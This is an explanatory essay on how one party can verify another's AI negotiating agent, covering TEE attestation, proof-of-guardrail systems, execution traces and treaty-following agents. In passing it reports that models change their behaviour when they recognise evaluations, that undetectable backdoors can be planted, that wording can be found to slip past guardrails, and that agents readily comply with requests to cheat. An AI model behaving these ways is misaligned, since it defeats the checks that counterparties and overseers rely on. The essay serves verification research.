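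The disclosure score measures how much an agent revealed in a single reply. Bottazzi and Park take higher disclosure as a sign that the agent believes it is safe, because under Stephenson and colleagues' theory, a rational seller that believes this should reveal everything. But an agent may have other reasons to hold back. It was instructed to balance progress on the deal against the risk of leaks, and an agent that planned to give details in its second message would score zero on the first. At least half of GPT-4o's replies after a passing attestation scored zero. In the two conditions with an attestation, the agent was also instructed to check it before replying, which may have influenced the results.

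The score doesn't measure whether the agent would have got a good price or obeyed its principal in other respects. But some results are worrying on any interpretation. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 revealed about 60% of the secret detail after a warning that their messages might leak.

Rose can avoid relying on her agent's judgement by checking the TEE's report on her own computer and sending the idea only if the report is valid. The agent then has no secret to reveal on a machine that failed the check. Rose still has to decide whether a valid report is good enough, given who has physical access to the machine.

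### Knowing the model but not what it will do

If Rose proves that her agent is a particular model by giving Bill a hash of its weights, he knows which model he is dealing with. But its behaviour also depends on her instructions, the conversation so far and situations that nobody has tested. Even with the same instructions and evidence, a model's behaviour can vary widely. In Bottazzi and Park's experiment, Grok 4 had a mean score of 0.599 after a passing attestation, with a standard deviation of 0.394 on a scale from 0 to 1.

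If the weights are public, Bill can run the model himself and test it thousands of times. Testing helps him learn how the model behaves in common situations, but it is less useful if the model can recognise a test. *Treaty-Following AI* cites evidence that some models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can in some cases plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect.

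Bill would therefore do better to limit what the agent can do than to rely on its character. An agent that can spend at most $600,000 can't lose more than that, whatever its training inclines it to do. Such limits work best for an agent's own principal, who sets them. To benefit from a limit on Rose's agent, Bill needs evidence that the limit is in force.

### Proving that a rule governs the agent's messages

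Rose may not want to publish her agent's instructions, because they include the worst deal she would accept. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep an agent private while proving that a public guardrail checks what it does. A guardrail is a program that blocks an agent's actions or messages if they break a rule.

Rose loads a public program containing the guardrail into a TEE, which measures it. She then loads her private agent, which the TEE doesn't measure. The agent can communicate with the outside world only through the public program. With each reply, Bill receives a signed report containing the program's measurement and a hash of his message and the reply. If the measurement matches the public program and the hash matches the exchange, he knows that the guardrail ran when the agent produced this reply.

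Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon's cloud for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They simulated 210 attacks by altering the guardrail, the report or the reply, and the verification detected all of them. The agent and guardrail took 25% to 38% longer to run in the TEE than outside it. The computer cost about 18 times as much as a typical one for such an agent, but still only $0.19 an hour.

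The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail may still miss a violation. Jin and colleagues tested one that recognised only 54% of unsafe content. Since the guardrail is public, Rose can also search in private for wording that gets past it. If the public program has a flaw, her unmeasured agent might be able to bypass the guardrail altogether. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

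A simpler rule would serve Bill better. Suppose the public program lets Rose's agent sign only agreements in which both caps change hands. A few lines of code can check this, and clever wording won't get around them. Bill would then know that the agent follows this one announced instruction. He still wouldn't know what else Rose told it or whether she will honour the agreement it signs.

### Tying an agreement to a declared agent

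A guardrail proof does not identify the agent. Grigor and colleagues designed verifiable execution traces, which tie each output to an agent's declared configuration, to stop operators from impersonating their own agents. Developers have already done this for financial gain. Rose would publish an identity document listing the agent's model, its tools, and how Bill can check each of them.

Many agents send their questions over the internet to a model that a company runs. For these agents, Grigor and colleagues use a notary, an independent service that helps Rose's computer operate the encrypted connection to the company. Neither the notary nor Rose can complete the connection alone. The notary can't read the messages, but it signs a commitment to them, and Rose can later show Bill selected parts. She can't change the model's answer without invalidating the proof.

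Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that attaches such a trace to every decision. A decision took 5.8 seconds with the notary and 4.2 seconds with a lighter method that passes the messages through a TEE. Both are fast enough for most negotiations. Bill has to trust the notary and the company that runs the model, but not Rose's computer.

If Rose hides the instructions she sent to the model, the trace shows Bill which model answered but not what she asked it to do. She can instead show him the instructions and hide only her passwords, but then he would see her lowest acceptable price if the instructions included it. The current design also can't show when an exchange took place, so Rose could present an old trace as new. Bill could prevent this by requiring the agent to include a nonce from him.

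Even a complete trace proves only that the agent agreed to the swap. To make Rose honour it, Bill still needs a court, a deposit, or an agent that controls the cap.

### Agents that refuse to break an agreement

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would obey a state's instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. If the state could act only through such agents, its leaders could not break the treaty by ordering a violation.

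The proposal addresses agents that are loyal to their principal but indifferent to the law. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, report them to the press or fear prosecution, but a loyal AI agent may do none of these. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. Such an agent might even break a treaty without orders if it judged that this would benefit its state. Other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

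In the simplest version, the agent reasons in writing before it acts. It looks for treaty provisions that might apply and considers the plausible interpretations of each. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body named in the treaty. It then estimates how likely the action is to violate the treaty, and refuses to act if that likelihood is above an agreed level.

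Language models already do some of this work well. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a 2025 international law competition, and the judges gave them average to superior scores. But the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determines its decision. Training that rewards a model for pleasing its users can lead it to favour interpretations that suit the state it represents, so two states' agents may read the same clause in opposite ways. The states could send such disputes to the arbitration body, or perhaps to a jointly built arbitrator.

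The states might also accept agents whose reasoning they can't follow, if extensive tests show that the agents reach acceptable conclusions. Each state would still be unsure which agents the other has deployed. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could publish the treaty and the standing instructions they give their agents, but acknowledges that they would still have to verify that the agents run, and keep running, with these inputs.

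Both sides also have to agree on which agents the treaty covers. If it covers only those in certain government departments, a state can give the forbidden task to another department, and if it covers every agent in the country, the state can still give the task to people. Rose's agent might reliably refuse an order to keep the red cap, but this helps Bill only if she can't keep it without the agent.
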